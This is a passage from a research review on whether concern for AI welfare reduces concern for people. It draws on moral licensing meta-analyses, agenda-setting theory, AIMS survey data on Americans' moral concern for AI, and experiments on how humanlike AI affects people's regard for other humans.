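In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott later applied two corrections for this bias to the published results. One reduced the average effect to −0.05, which is practically zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18. They suspected that the first estimate was too low and the second too high.

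Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, may have found why the results vary. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated those in which somebody observed the participants from those in which nobody did. The last column below gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if licensing exists than if it doesn't:

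| Condition | Average effect | After correction for publication bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |
| Unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

A Bayes factor of 0.11 means the data are about nine times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. People seem to use a good deed to justify themselves to others more than to their own conscience. If so, a woman who quietly pays for a neighbor's cat to see the vet would have no less reason to help the neighbor, while a celebrity who has just posed with rescued piglets might feel safer refusing a hospital's request. However, whether participants were observed was not randomly assigned across the 115 experiments, so the experiments with and without observation may also differ in other ways.

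A first good deed can also lead to more help. Ferguson (2024) found this in "foot-in-the-door" studies, where people agree to a small request and then receive a larger one. When the requests were charitable, early agreement increased later helping by 0.44 standard deviations. An animal charity that persuades someone to help for the first time could therefore make that person more likely to help the next charity that asks.

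Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists other conditions that individual studies have linked to each pattern. Licensing tends to follow good deeds that are recent or require no sacrifice, and consistency tends to follow deeds that are long past or required sacrifice. People are also more likely to relax if they see a good deed as progress toward a goal than if they see it as a sign of commitment. On that account, sharing a video about pigs is more likely to lead to licensing than giving up bacon for ten years. But Donnelly notes that researchers don't understand these conditions well, so they are a weak basis for predicting what any group of advocates will do.

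### How others judge the helper

In *Biased Benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2022) studied how people judge someone who helps socially distant people with resources that could have helped someone closer, when the distant people would benefit more. Participants in four studies judged such help less morally acceptable. They also thought it reflected badly on the helper's relationships, and they were less willing to cooperate with the helper afterward.

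The difference remained when the close and distant people were equally far away, so physical distance did not explain it. Participants seem to have been bothered that the helper passed over someone she had a closer relationship with.

*Biased Benevolence* examines how people judge those who help strangers, so it doesn't show that such people neglect their families. It does suggest why accusing them of neglect is effective. A brother who learns that his sister gave $5,000 to a fund for farmed fish while he was behind on his rent may trust her less, whatever she feels for him. If he then stops confiding in her, they will grow apart, and an observer could mistake this for a loss of concern on her side. His reaction might be stronger than if she had given to human strangers, since fish are more distant. Helping a pet that the whole family loves might provoke no such reaction.

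Fear of such reactions could also discourage people from helping distant beings, so some gifts that would have displaced help for relatives may never happen.

### Competition for the public agenda

Individuals can sometimes take up a new cause without dropping another, but a newspaper's front page has room for only so many stories. In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of the public agenda, in which an issue can gain prominence only if others lose it, because news organizations have limited space and their audiences have limited time and attention. Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and a recession, three issues that had competed for American attention.

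Pollsters often measure the agenda by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. If each person names one problem, the shares for all problems add up to 100 percent, and the changes in those shares must add up to zero:

*Δp*₁ + *Δp*₂ + … + *Δp*ₙ = 0

Here *p*₁ is the share of people who name the first problem, *n* is the number of problems, and *Δ* is the change between two polls. If the share naming animal welfare rises by 2 percentage points, the shares for other problems must fall by 2 percentage points in total. The poll works like the fixed-points task with one point per person, so it doesn't measure how strongly people care.

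The equation also doesn't determine which problems lose attention. If animal welfare gains 2 points, taxation might lose all 2, or twenty problems might lose a tenth of a point each. Some problems can gain attention alongside a new one, as unemployment did when COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change.

### Extinction and present harms from AI

A 2023 dispute over AI offered a test of this kind of competition. That spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4, prominent researchers warned that AI might pose an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Critics objected that the warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, noticed that both sides were giving almost no evidence for their views, so he gathered evidence on whether the warnings had drawn attention away from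 those harms.

He looked at five indicators:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- **Google searches.** Interest in most present harms, and in the people and organizations working on them, was as high after the warnings as before, or higher.
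- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $0.57 million over five years.
- **Environmentalism.** Attention to climate change did not clearly stop people from dealing with older problems such as air pollution.

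Grunewald concluded that the warnings had probably not reduced attention or resources for present harms so far. But public interest in all aspects of AI was growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which could have hidden a reduction. If searches for algorithmic bias rose by half but would have doubled without the warnings, the warnings would have reduced attention to bias.

He tried to correct for this by adjusting the search data for general interest in AI. Of the 14 topics he examined, existential risk had a clearly negative estimated effect on two, copyright and "AI ethics," and a clearly positive effect on two others, the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. The intervals for the other ten included zero. The largest effects in either direction were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

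These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured influenced both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topics. Grunewald says this assumption is unlikely to hold and the evidence is weak. For example, a single news story could easily mention both Bender and extinction. The warnings may also have made more people curious about AI in general, and the adjustment would remove that benefit to the other topics from the estimates.

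The grants are weak evidence too, because a foundation can take months to decide, and some grants may have been in progress before the warnings. Grunewald's indicators end in late 2023, so they can't show slower changes. Both sides of the dispute were also concerned with harm to people, whereas the welfare of AI systems involves a different kind of victim. Attention to it might therefore reduce concern about bias even if the warnings did not.

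Grunewald came to think that the argument over whether existential risk was a distraction was itself a distraction. People who called it one mostly doubted that the risk was real, and agreeing on that would have ended most of the dispute. The same may be true of Suleyman's objection to model welfare, which rests largely on his view that today's AI is not conscious.

### How much could AI welfare research take?

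We can set an upper bound on the financial loss without knowing what donors would otherwise have done. We assume the worst case, that every dollar spent on AI welfare research would have gone to a charity for people, and compare that spending with total giving to such charities.

American taxpayers deducted $226 billion in charitable gifts in 2017, according to Deryugina and Marx. If a tenth of this went to animals, the environment and other causes not focused on people, about $203 billion would remain. The figure is old and excludes foundations, companies and donors who don't itemize, so it understates what people in need receive and makes any loss look larger by comparison.

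For spending on AI welfare, suppose that 200 people work on it full-time at a cost of $300,000 each. This is an assumption, chosen to be generous for so new a field, and it comes to $60 million a year. The share is then:

$60 million ÷ $203 billion ≈ 0.03 percent

At $60 million a year, AI welfare research would take at most 3 cents of every $100 from charities for people. To take 1 percent, it would have to cost about $2 billion a year, enough for nearly 6,800 researchers at the same cost per researcher. The share rises in proportion to spending, so $600 million a year would take at most 30 cents of every $100.

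A small share of all charity could still be a large share of one cause's funding. If all $60 million came from donors who would otherwise have given it to a field with a $300 million budget, that field would lose a fifth of its money. AI safety research is more exposed to this than food banks are, because donors to nonhuman causes may also be interested in AI safety.

The calculation also includes only money, not time. Few scientists know how to test for consciousness, and one who spends a year testing chatbots can't spend that year testing patients who are awake but unable to respond. A legislative committee that holds a hearing on the legal status of AI has one less day for housing. Users also give time to their AI companions, which was Bryson's concern.

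Finally, spending could grow. If it began at $60 million and doubled every year, it would pass 1 percent of the 2017 total in a little over five years. The worst-case assumption would then matter much more, but donors' behavior after tornadoes and earthquakes suggests that it is too pessimistic.

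## Surveys of concern for AI systems

Most of the evidence so far concerns animals, nature or other people. If AI systems are another distant group in the moral circle, this evidence suggests that people who care more about animals and human outgroups should also care somewhat more about AI systems. It also suggests that concern for AI systems should rank far below concern for people, since the average American already rates chimpanzees and dolphins below foreigners.

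"Somewhat more" could be a very small difference. In the first study with the Moral Expansiveness Scale, ratings of chimpanzees, dolphins and cows correlated at 0.36 with ratings of human outgroups. Suppose ratings of AI correlate at 0.4 with ratings of those animals. If ratings of AI and outgroups are related only through ratings of the animals, they will correlate at 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.14.

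The correlation could even be negative. When AI and animals correlate at *a*, and animals and outgroups at *b*, the correlation between AI and outgroups can lie anywhere between these limits:

*ab* − √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)] and *ab* + √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

In this example, the range is −0.71 to almost 1, so people who care about AI could resemble animal lovers and still be colder than average toward foreigners. Researchers have to ask about AI directly to find out whether they are.

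### Three waves of the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group that studies digital minds, has tracked American opinion on AI since 2021 through its AIMS survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, in which 1,232 adults answered questions in November and December 2021, with answers weighted to match the census. Respondents read that sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, then said whether they agreed with statements such as "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong." They also rated how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains.

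Among respondents with an opinion, about 75 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, 48 percent agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, and about a quarter said that AI welfare was one of the most important social issues in the world. An average of 17 percent of respondents chose "no opinion" on questions of this kind. If the share was similar for the moral circle question, about 40 percent of all respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included.

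Such percentages depend heavily on the wording. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, found that agreement with statements favoring future moral consideration ranged from 9.4 to 70 percent across five earlier studies, which also differed in whom they asked. AIMS is more useful for comparing years because its questions stay nearly the same.

The second wave came in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 answers and indices from 1,169 adults with those from 2021, and only nine had changed significantly. People felt more threatened by AI, attributed more mental capacity to it, and expressed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. Support for welfare standards and agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect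 both fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) adds a supplementary survey from 2023, bringing the total to 3,500 responses, and reports a significant increase in mind perception and moral concern. The item-by-item comparison suggests a more modest change. After ChatGPT's release, Americans were more impressed by AI and more worried about it, but not clearly more willing to protect AI systems.

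*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares surveys from November and December 2024 of a representative sample of 1,099 adults and another 1,510 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI, even after adjustment for demographic differences. Much of the research on AI and morality relies on Prolific, so it may understate the public's moral concern for AI.

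It also fits poorly with the first prediction. The Prolific sample was more liberal and had about twice the share of vegetarians and vegans, so the evidence about animals suggests it should have shown more concern for AI. But its members had also used AI much more, and more of them rejected the idea that sentient AI already exists (64 percent, compared with 45 percent of the representative sample). Familiarity may have made them more skeptical. Another wave followed in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

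### AI below animals, and animals below people

Each respondent to the AIMS survey judged whether AIs, animals and the environment deserve to be included in the moral circle, and whether the welfare of each is among the most important social issues. In both 2021 and 2023, agreement was lowest for AIs on both questions. In 2021, whether respondents were judging AIs, animals or the environment accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in answers to the first question and 34 percent for the second.

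In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a sample of the American public about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel something. More people supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

Neither comparison includes concern for humans. AIMS has no question about whether humans belong in the moral circle, presumably because nearly everyone would say yes. Pauketat and Anthis made a more direct comparison in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (2022), asking 283 Americans whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely), answers averaged 1.92 for AIs that existed in 2021 and 3.15 for future ones.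 In the samples that Law and colleagues analyzed in 2026, both liberals and conservatives rated family and friends far above AI. The second prediction therefore holds.

One study in the 2021 review, by Bartneck and Keijsers, found no significant difference in how acceptable people thought it was to abuse a human or a robot, although other researchers found less moral consideration for artificial beings. People may condemn someone who kicks a robot because of what it suggests about his character, as they might condemn someone who stamps on a doll. That judgment would not require any concern for the robot.

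### Who cares about AI

The first prediction has weaker support. In the 2021 wave of AIMS, people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment tended to give more to AI. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern for one kind of entity may extend to others, but they acknowledge that a tendency to agree with statements could have affected the answers.

Vegans in the 2021 wave also gave AI more consideration than meat-eaters did, and a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain what people eat. But vegans made up only 0.5 percent of the representative sample in 2024, and if their share was similar in 2021, the result is based on about six vegans.

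Pauketat and Anthis tested many more possible predictors. Their participants also placed animals such as chimpanzees and groups such as refugees in their moral circles, but the study treated those ratings as an outcome rather than a predictor, so the question can't be answered exactly from their coefficients. The first four rows of the table are the nearest substitutes. Each number is a standardized coefficient, which shows how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and previously entered predictors are held constant. The signs in the first column are reversed from the published ones because the original scale measured how far people exclude AI.

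| Predictor | Includes AI in moral concern | Attributes a mind to future AI | Width of moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet that restricts animal products | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Friends and family put humans first | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Sees self as a global citizen | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Prefers group hierarchy | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Prejudice against non-biological beings | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
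| Identifies as a science fiction fan | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Believes technology can have a spirit | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Positive emotions about AI | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The twelve coefficients in the first four rows are small, though most have the predicted sign. After correction for the number of tests, only two were statistically significant: the one between human-first norms and including AI, and the one between global citizenship and the width of the moral circle. The first is partly circular, because the norms measure asked respondents what people important to them think and do, and one item was that those people think AIs cannot have feelings.

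Attitudes to technology were the best predictors of concern for AI. Someone who grew up on *Star Trek* and enjoys talking to their phone is more likely to favor AI rights than someone who gives to refugees and doesn't eat meat.

Social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy among groups, predicted attitudes toward AI even more weakly than it predicts attitudes toward animals. It correlated at 0.42 with speciesism in Caviola and colleagues' data, but at only 0.16 with prejudice against non-biological beings in Pauketat and Anthis's data. The samples had 242 and 283 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the AI sample was politically liberal and scored low on social dominance, and a correlation usually shrinks when few people score high.

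Participants could also donate part of a $2 bonus to groups that work to reduce nonhuman suffering, including two animal charities and organizations concerned with long-term risks. They gave 29 cents on average, and the most popular recipients were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. Those who supported protective policies for AI gave slightly more (a correlation of 0.13). Diet was the best predictor of donations, though it had hardly predicted attitudes to AI.

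### Conservatives and supercomputers

Liberals usually extend more concern than conservatives to distant beings, so one might expect them to care more about AI. In Pauketat and Anthis's study, more conservative participants were more likely to exclude AI from moral concern, but the association (a coefficient of 0.17) was not quite statistically significant after correction.

In 2026, Law and colleagues found the opposite, with conservatives giving artificial beings such as supercomputers slightly more moral concern than liberals did, although liberals gave more to marginalized people and the environment. Dolan reports these results, which come from the scale that 3,201 people completed in the four earlier online samples.

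The wording of the questions may explain the conflict. In the 2024 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of each gap between their two samples came from differences in politics. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the representative sample averaged 3.14 and the Prolific sample 2.83, a difference of 0.31. Multiplying politics' share of a gap by the size of the gap, then dividing by 0.31, gives the implied effect of one step toward the conservative end:

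- Support for treating sentient AI well: −0.268 × 0.19 ÷ 0.31 = −0.16
- Moral concern for particular kinds of AI: 0.017 × 0.43 ÷ 0.31 = +0.02

Conservatives supported the good treatment of *sentient* AI less than liberals did, but the two groups showed almost the same concern for particular kinds of AI, such as personal assistants and factory robots. Asking about a supercomputer is like asking about these particular kinds, since nothing on Law's scale requires it to feel anything. Statements about sentience and mistreatment resemble the language of other rights movements, which may appeal more to liberals. Someone asked about a supercomputer may instead think of a valuable machine that nobody should damage.

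The difference was small, and it may instead have arisen because liberals are warier of the companies that make AI, or by chance in those four samples. But if the difference is real, the generalization that liberals have wider moral circles poorly predicts who will campaign for AI.

### Whether AI belongs on the same dimension as animals

Some people may be more generous than others toward every kind of being, in which case ratings of refugees, chickens and chatbots should all rise together. Pauketat and Anthis examined this with a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to vary together. A loading shows how closely a question belongs to a group, with 0 meaning not at all. The table gives loadings for some of the beings that participants placed in or outside their moral circles:

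| Being | Familiar people and animals | Unfamiliar beings | AI rights and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | 0.78 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Refugee | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Chicken | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Apple tree | 0.28 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| AI | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Concern for chimpanzees and chickens groups mostly with concern for refugees, while concern for robots and AI groups partly with concern for apple trees and partly with answers to questions about AI policy. This is evidence that concern for animals is more closely related to concern for people than concern for AI is to either. However, the analysis was exploratory, with 283 participants, and the groups can be correlated, so someone who scores high on one may still tend to score high on another.

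The same study seems at first to show that people with wider moral circles are more willing to campaign for AI rights, with a correlation of 0.24. But two of the twelve ratings that make up the width of the circle were for robots and AI. Let *A* be the sum of those two ratings, *T* the total of all twelve and *Y* willingness to campaign. If the other ten ratings had nothing to do with *Y*, the correlation between *T* and *Y* would still be:

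*r*(*T*, *Y*) = *r*(*A*, *Y*) × SD(*A*) ÷ SD(*T*)

The standard deviation of the total was 4.78. If the sum of the AI ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlated at 0.6 with willingness to campaign, both plausible guesses, the AI ratings would contribute 0.6 × 1.5 ÷ 4.78, or about 0.19, to the correlation between the total and willingness to campaign. Most of the apparent link between a wide moral circle and support for AI rights could therefore come from the AI ratings.

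Age differences also suggest that concern for AI is separate from how widely people care in general. Participants aged 18 to 25 averaged 2.96 out of 7 on willingness to campaign for AI rights, compared with 1.67 among those aged 58 to 76, but the width of their moral circles did not differ significantly. The oldest group had only 22 participants.

Concern for animals may spread more readily to AI that resembles an animal. Manoli and Pauketat (2023) define moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behavior from one setting to another. They give the example of children who extend their moral consideration of a living dog to a robot dog. A language model has no fur or face, so a child who is fond of dogs has less reason to care about the model.

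The most direct test would compare each person's ratings of AI with the same person's ratings of people. Law and colleagues' four online samples contain both, and their sample of 899 people rated technological agents alongside relatives, outgroups and animals. The averages for liberals and conservatives don't show whether people who rated supercomputers highly rated their relatives or foreigners lower. With 3,201 people, a correlation as small as 0.06 would be easy to detect, but it would only compare different people and wouldn't show whether a person's concern for humans falls as their concern for AI rises.

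### AI as a rival

Many people expect AI, unlike hens, to compete with humans for jobs, and a being that threatens someone's livelihood may get less sympathy than a harmless one. AIMS has measured perceived threat in every wave. In 2021, people who felt threatened were more likely to say that AIs should be subservient to humans and to favor caution in developing sentient AI, but favoring caution was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AI.

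The 2023 results are less clear. Perceived threat from AI rose, concern for particular kinds of AI did not fall, and support for protecting sentient AI fell by an amount that could be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attention to the risks of AI may reduce concern for its welfare. The two 2024 samples showed the opposite pattern. Prolific users felt less threatened by AI than the other sample did, and also showed less concern for it.

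Pauketat and Anthis found that fear of losing jobs or safety to AI barely predicted whether people excluded AI from moral concern (0.07 in the study's original units, and not statistically significant). They also asked whether AIs should eventually be entitled to share humanity's resources, which is close to the claim that concern for AI takes something from people. They dropped this question from the threat scale because its answers did not fit with answers to the other questions. So researchers have measured fear of AI repeatedly, but have learned little about whether people think AI's welfare conflicts with their own.

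People also consider an AI system's behavior when deciding whether it deserves moral concern, which they don't do with chickens. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), participants made 13 choices between descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random. Giving a system a human-like body raised its chance of receiving moral consideration by 16 percentage points on average, compared with no body. Describing it as making moral judgments to a great extent raised the chance by 24 points, compared with not at all. Concern for AI may therefore be easier to lose than concern for chickens, because an AI system that harms someone could forfeit it.

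### Doubt about sentience

Few people doubt that dogs can suffer, but most are unsure whether AI can or think it can't. In the 2024 representative sample, 17 percent believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45 percent did not, and 38 percent were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. Caviola gives a lower figure in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, saying that only about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle.

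Low concern for AI is ambiguous because it can reflect doubt that AI feels anything or little care for it if it does. A person's concern for a chatbot can be written as *p* × *w*, where *p* is the chance she gives that it feels anything and *w* is how much she would care if it did. Someone with *p* = 0.05 and *w* = 80 has a concern of 4, as does someone with *p* = 0.8 and *w* = 5, so they would give the same answer to a simple question about moral concern. If strong scientific evidence convinced both people that the chatbot was sentient, the first person's concern would rise to 80 and the second's to 5.

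AIMS partly removes the ambiguity because its questions are about AIs defined as sentient. These AIs still ranked below animals, so doubt about AI sentience is probably not the only reason for the lower ranking, although some respondents may not have accepted the premise. On average, about 17 percent of respondents had no opinion on how to treat sentient AI, compared with 4 percent for the questions about animals. Many of the answers about AI are therefore probably less settled.

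### Companies and companions

A meat company profits if people care less about pigs, but AI companies could profit from either concern or indifference toward AI systems. A company that sells a companion chatbot may want users to think it has feelings, while a company that rents out AI labor may prefer that nobody asks whether its systems have them. People who suspect that a chatbot's apparent feelings are a sales tactic could withhold sympathy that they would give to an animal.

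Researchers have measured trust in AI companies, but not the effect of distrust on whether people think a chatbot's interests count. *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that only 23 percent of American adults trusted AI companies in 2023. Pauketat reports that trust in the industry helps predict which regulations people support.

Attachment could raise concern for AI faster than it raises concern for farmed animals, because people talk with chatbots but never meet the chickens they eat. Positive emotions about AI were among the best predictors of concern in Pauketat and Anthis's study. In the 2021 wave of AIMS, however, people who owned AI devices showed no more moral consideration for AI than others after adjustment, while people who read or watched more about AI did. Owning a device such as a robot vacuum cleaner is a poor measure of attachment, though.

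Pauketat also describes a survey and interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose attitudes to AI differed. Such users are a better group in which to study attachment, but affection for one companion may not extend to AI in general. In the survey of children that Taylor and Signal describe, attachment to a pet was unrelated to empathy, and someone who would grieve for their Replika may feel nothing for a customer-service bot. Time spent with a companion chatbot could still replace time with people, as Bryson feared, or time watching television. AIMS can't show which, because it measures how often people interact with AI but not how much time they spend with friends or family.

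## Experiments on whether attention to AI changes regard for people

Experiments can test whether starting to care about AI makes people care less about humans, but most of the relevant ones change something other than moral concern for AI. Some make people more afraid of AI, some make AI seem more able to feel, and some only remind people that robots are taking jobs.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

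*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Grunewald had looked for such distraction in grants and web searches, while Hoes and Gilardi looked for it in individuals, using three preregistered experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

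Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks and immediate harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. The researchers realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second study, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, with an asterisk where the change was statistically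 significant after correction for the number of tests:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but no less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first study, they thought it was more capable of both, as affect generalization predicts.

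The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, a change that narrowly missed significance after correction. Biased hiring software may have seemed less serious compared with the end of humanity. But the same participants rated immediate harms as slightly more likely. The two changes nearly cancel out for someone who would otherwise have rated both likelihood and impact at 7, since the product of the two ratings falls only from 49 to 48.4.

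The drop did not recur in the third study. Its P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. The two estimates also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Only the second study included British participants, who may have reacted differently. Another difference is that participants in the second study each rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while those in the third rated all the statements.

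Reading five headlines is brief exposure, and a year of such news might have a different effect. Asking about the immediate harms in the questionnaire also reminded participants of them. Readers outside a survey get no such reminder of problems they have stopped reading about, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether attention to one problem reduces attention to others. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, which comes closer to testing whether concern is limited, but the main text of their article does not report the results.

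In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. That is a reasonable conclusion about individuals, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

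These experiments compare two kinds of concern for humans, since fearing AI is different from having moral concern for it. Still, they suggest that a dramatic and speculative problem need not make ordinary ones seem unimportant. News that a chatbot might be suffering would also be dramatic and speculative, so a reader might take it seriously and still worry about a translator who lost his job to the chatbot. But she might also resent being asked to pity the chatbot, and headlines about extinction could not have produced that reaction.

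### Machines that seem to have feelings

Experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) suggest that seeing a mind in AI can make people treat other humans worse. The proposed mechanism is assimilation, in which judgments of two things move closer together. For example, after thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because he becomes part of their picture of the group. Similarly, someone who sees feelings in a robot may start to think of robots and people as alike. Since the robot still seems to have much less of a mind than a person does, she then sees people as less human.

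In the first experiment, participants watched Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dance or do parkour. They said how much they supported replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with wristbands. In later experiments, participants read about AI with or without emotional abilities. Some then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose to enter a lottery for either an Amazon or a Costco gift card. Others could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human customer service staff.

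| Emotional machine or comparison | Participants | Outcome | Emotional machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dancing, or doing parkour | 195 | Support for poor working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| AI therapist, or AI that summarizes surveys | 651 | Seeing people as less human (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Article saying AI can "feel" emotions, or that it can't | 280 | Chose the Amazon card | 65% | 52% |
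| Assistant that responds to emotions, or one that writes summaries | 331 | Gave the bonus to human staff | 37% | 50% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The 651 participants included a third group, who read about an AI that diagnoses illness. They thought it was more intelligent than the survey program but no more able to feel, and they did not see people as significantly less human. Seeing feelings in a machine therefore seems to affect how people see other humans more than seeing intelligence in it does.

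In the gift card experiment, participants also rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). When the article said AI could feel, participants rated AI 14.3 points higher and the stranger 5.7 points lower. In the customer service experiment, the AI's rating was 10.5 points higher and a human operator's was 4.6 points lower. In both experiments, the human's rating dropped about 4 points for every 10 the AI's rose. It would have dropped the full 10 if people had a fixed amount of regard to share between humans and machines.

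Another experiment is more direct evidence against a fixed supply of concern. Kim and McGill showed 451 participants the same videos of Atlas, but told some of them that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. In a pretest, this extra description did not change how much mind participants saw in the robot. Among participants who were not given the description, those who watched the robot dance saw people as less human than those who watched it do parkour (3.32 vs. 2.99, where higher means less human). Among those who were given it, the ones who watched the dance saw people as more human (2.83 vs. 3.16). The effect of the robot's apparent mind on regard for people depended on whether the robot seemed comparable to a person.

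The comparison groups make the size of the harm somewhat uncertain. In the gift card experiment, the article saying that AI can't feel also described the "human empathy and intuition" that AI lacks. That description may have raised readers' opinion of people, so the other article may not have lowered it. The therapist experiment used a more neutral comparison, a survey program, and the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

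Kim and McGill found the main result again with other products. In the *Methodological Details Appendix*, they report that people who read about a smart mirror that encouraged them during workouts were more supportive of poor working conditions than those who read about one that measured their posture. The gift card result also recurred, with 93 percent choosing an Amazon card after reading that AI could respond to feelings and 74 percent after reading that it would never have feelings. These replications come from the same researchers, so they don't rule out flaws in the methods the experiments share.

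The appendix also describes an experiment on giving to a charity for people. In it, 844 Americans read about a furniture website with or without an AI designer. For half of them, the site had a talking mascot, and its AI, if it had one, held natural conversations. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 reward they would give to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity:

| Website | Humanlike | Not humanlike |
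|---|---|---|
| With an AI designer | $13.18 | $17.16 |
| Without AI | $16.41 | $14.01 |

People offered about $4 less after reading about the humanlike AI than after reading about the plainer one, an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. But the website without AI may be a better baseline, and the humanlike AI reduced offers by only 83 cents compared with it. The plainer AI seems to have raised offers by about $3, although that difference was not quite significant. So it is unclear whether the humanlike AI made people less generous or the plainer one made them more generous.

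None of these participants said how much a machine's interests should count. A customer can find an assistant humanlike and still delete it without hesitation. Participants who gave less to people kept the money for themselves, so none of it went to AI. If the effect is real, it works by changing what people think humans are like, and it could harm customer service staff even if nobody campaigned for AI welfare.

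The effect is also the opposite of what Costello and Hodson found with animals. In their work, people who read that animals are like humans humanized immigrants more. Perhaps a suffering pig reminds readers of the pain and hunger that all people share, while a dancing robot makes them think a machine could imitate people's feelings. None of the studies discussed here tested this explanation by likening animals and AI to humans in the same experiment.

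### Robots as a common outsider

Robots might also improve people's regard for one another by making human differences seem small. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but unlike robots, both are flesh and blood. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) calls the resulting sense of closeness to all humans panhumanism and tests the idea in six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

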